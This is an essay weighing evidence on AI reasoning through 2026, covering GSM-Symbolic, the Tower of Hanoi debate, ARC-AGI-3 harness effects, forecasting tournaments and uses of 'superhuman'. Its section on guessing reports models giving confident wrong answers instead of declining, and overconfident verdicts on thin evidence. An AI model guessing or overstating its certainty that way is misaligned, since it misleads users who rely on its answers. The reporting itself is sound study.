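A model that can reason should solve a problem equally well when its names or numbers change. In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from a well-known set of school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorized the originals.

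The team then added to each problem a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on the altered problems fell by about 66 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by about 18 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

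This was good evidence that the models of 2024 often matched a problem to a familiar pattern, such as the school exercise in which nearly every number belongs in the calculation. But the reasoning model was far less affected than the weakest ones. The team also did not test people on the altered problems, and some of them would surely have subtracted the kiwis too.

#### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied the size of problems while keeping their rules the same. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and move the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves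 and 10 discs need 1,023.

Reasoning models solved small versions of the problems, but their accuracy fell to zero above a certain size. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the procedure for solving the problems. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not reason at all.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed the model Claude Opus as an author, appeared within days. In the test's river-crossing puzzles, pairs of travellers must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The reply pointed out that these puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test counted the models as having failed them. It also argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the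 models could write. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the 15-disc version.

The complaint about impossible puzzles was right, but output limits explain only some of the failures. The models could write about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, that is enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 discs but not 13, and the models began to fail well before that. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

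Even a sharp collapse in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. A model that got each move right 99.9 percent of the time would complete 8 discs without an error in 77 percent of attempts, 10 discs in 36 percent and 12 discs in less than 2 percent. A person writing out the 4,095 moves for 12 discs would probably slip too. The experiment showed that those models were unreliable at long, repetitive work without tools, which matters in practice but is a much narrower finding than the paper's title suggested.

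These studies tested models that are now long out of date, but Khaitan and colleagues accidentally produced evidence on the same question for a 2026 model. They left a condition out of their versions of two conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra correctly solved the problems as worded. A model that only matched familiar patterns would have been more likely to miss the change and attempt the usual problem. However, these are only two cases, and a good colleague would also have asked whether the condition was missing by mistake.

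### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles so that memory helps little. In ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed on their first try.

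The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was 0.51 percent, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that could refute an Erdős conjecture.

Much of the problem was in the official test software, or harness. *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the old record instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose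 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, so the original score understated what the model could do. But 38.3 percent was still far below the human level. Zeng and colleagues then reached 95 percent with the same model by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. (Their method was somewhat generous, because they reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.)

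In September, GPT-6 Astra did far better with a harness that preserved its reasoning than with ARC Prize's standard one, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Later models show the same gap. The December figures in this table come from Faisal:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
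| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not given |

The model and the software it ran with both contributed to the higher score, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes it to the software. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3 percent with similar software, although on a different set of games. The higher score better measures what the model can do when people run it as its developer intended, and the standard score is better for comparing companies.

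In one of the runs that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up. By this measure, the model learns a new game more efficiently than most people, which is the best evidence so far against the view that models can only handle what they have seen before.

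ARC Prize still does not call the model generally intelligent. The games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a definite goal, even if players must discover it. Success is as easy to check in these games as in mathematics, so the results can't show how a model performs when nobody agrees on what counts as success.

A high score on such puzzles may not require general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test that uses still pictures instead of games, the winning contest score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Faisal mentions another entry, a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It scored 36 percent on the public leaderboard.

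### Uneven abilities

People often call AI ability "jagged", as in the title of The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, because a model can be brilliant at one task and poor at another that looks easier. Among the top models, the differences between mathematics and programming are now small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on an index Epoch AI compiles from many tests, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Overall, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Strength in one field evidently tends to come with strength in the other. Both believers in general ability and skeptics would expect this, the skeptics because programs can check answers in both fields.

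Forecasting is a better test of the disagreement. Questions about elections or wars can't have memorized answers if the events haven't happened yet, and they call for judgment about people and institutions. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on such questions. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reversed that opinion. AI systems then held five of the top ten places in a large public tournament, including first place. On another test, ForecastBench, researchers could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters. (De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters.)

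Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI systems equalled or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions. These systems were usually specialized, and ordinary chatbots were about six months behind. Alexander did not know how well this performance would carry over to other kinds of questions, such as how a candidate's election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are also harder to score, because if the candidate loses, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won.

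The success in forecasting suggests that strong AI reasoning extends beyond mathematics and code. Being able to check answers may still be important, since every traditional forecasting question eventually gets a clear answer.

#### Guessing

Models are much more uneven in how they handle questions they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported these rates:

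| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 4% |

If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions. The one with a rate of 4 percent would give only one or two wrong answers, so a user could trust it far more.

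GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but it guesses more than half the time when it lacks a fact. A model can therefore solve hard puzzles and still guess instead of saying that it doesn't have an answer. With preserved reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon did nearly as well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it rarely guesses, so this fault is avoidable in language models.

Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and state them confidently. This is a fair reply to the view that a single invented fact rules out intelligence. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a model performs at expert level, because clients rely on experts to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people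 tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was similarly overconfident about which conjectures it could solve.

In mathematics, a proof checker can make up for this weakness. Elsewhere, the user usually has to notice the error.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

In October 2025, Bubeck called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" after it found a paper faster than a mathematician could. People also use "superhuman" to describe a system that outperforms most experts, or one that can do what no human could. They often treat evidence for one of these meanings as evidence for another.

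The evidence for speed is strong. In the second round of First Proof, ChatGPT needed less than a day for a problem that had taken two people months to solve. But speed alone doesn't show general reasoning, since pocket calculators are also faster than people. Elapsed time also doesn't measure total work. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, the figure in Yicai's headline, but there were about 10,000 of them. If all of them worked the whole time, the total was about a century of agent time.

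Showing that a model is better than most experts requires comparing it with experts on the same task. Forecasting tournaments provide direct support for the claim because people and models answer the same questions. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with members of the public, which supports "better than most people" at learning simple games. Nobody has run a proper contest in mathematics, but models have solved some problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. It's reasonable to conclude that the best models now beat most mathematicians at finding proofs for clearly stated problems, particularly outside each mathematician's specialty. None of these results supports the same conclusion for medicine, law or management.

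A result can be new and still be within human ability. Wood thought that experts would have refuted the unit distance conjecture themselves if someone had asked them to look for a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of superhuman reasoning, since many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years. But Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof shows what a person and a machine can do together. No human could have written its 17 million lines of code unaided or produced the 372 October results in a few weeks. Both exceed human ability in volume and breadth, but a person might still have been able to come up with the deepest single idea in them.

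Chen and colleagues define "superhuman" in yet another way, as a level that requires revolutionary breakthroughs of a kind that a few humans have made. A system could therefore reach it without surpassing Einstein. There is a good case that the mathematical results since September reach that level within mathematics.

Many mathematicians consider new theories the greatest achievements in their field, because a good theory changes which questions people ask. François Charton, an AI engineer at the company Axiom, told Physics World in May 2026 that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" and would stay that way for some time. The problems AI has solved are only indirect evidence of whether it can build theories, because someone else posed the questions. ARC Prize wants its next test, due in early 2027, to measure what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying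 known ideas and creating new ones.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Charton's expectation may prove correct, but similar ones have a bad record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

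Todd, who is more optimistic about AI than most, had expected a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. The forecast was too low partly because Epoch AI had by then corrected many faulty problems that had held scores down. Some of the other forecasts were about company revenue, which is weak evidence about reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. In January, the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. Cotra's central forecast was that this figure would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in early March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra thought the forecast looked much too low (*I underestimated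 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026).

ARC Prize made the same kind of mistake about its own test. It expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, but GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many.

Other predictions have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, a development the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months.

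This record is a good reason to doubt skeptics who argue that models will keep failing at a task because they fail at it now. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from notoriously poor scores to nearly perfect ones within about two months. The record is much less useful against skeptics who say that nobody has tested a model's judgment in a particular field. Progress in mathematics may make success in that field more likely, but models still need to be tested there.
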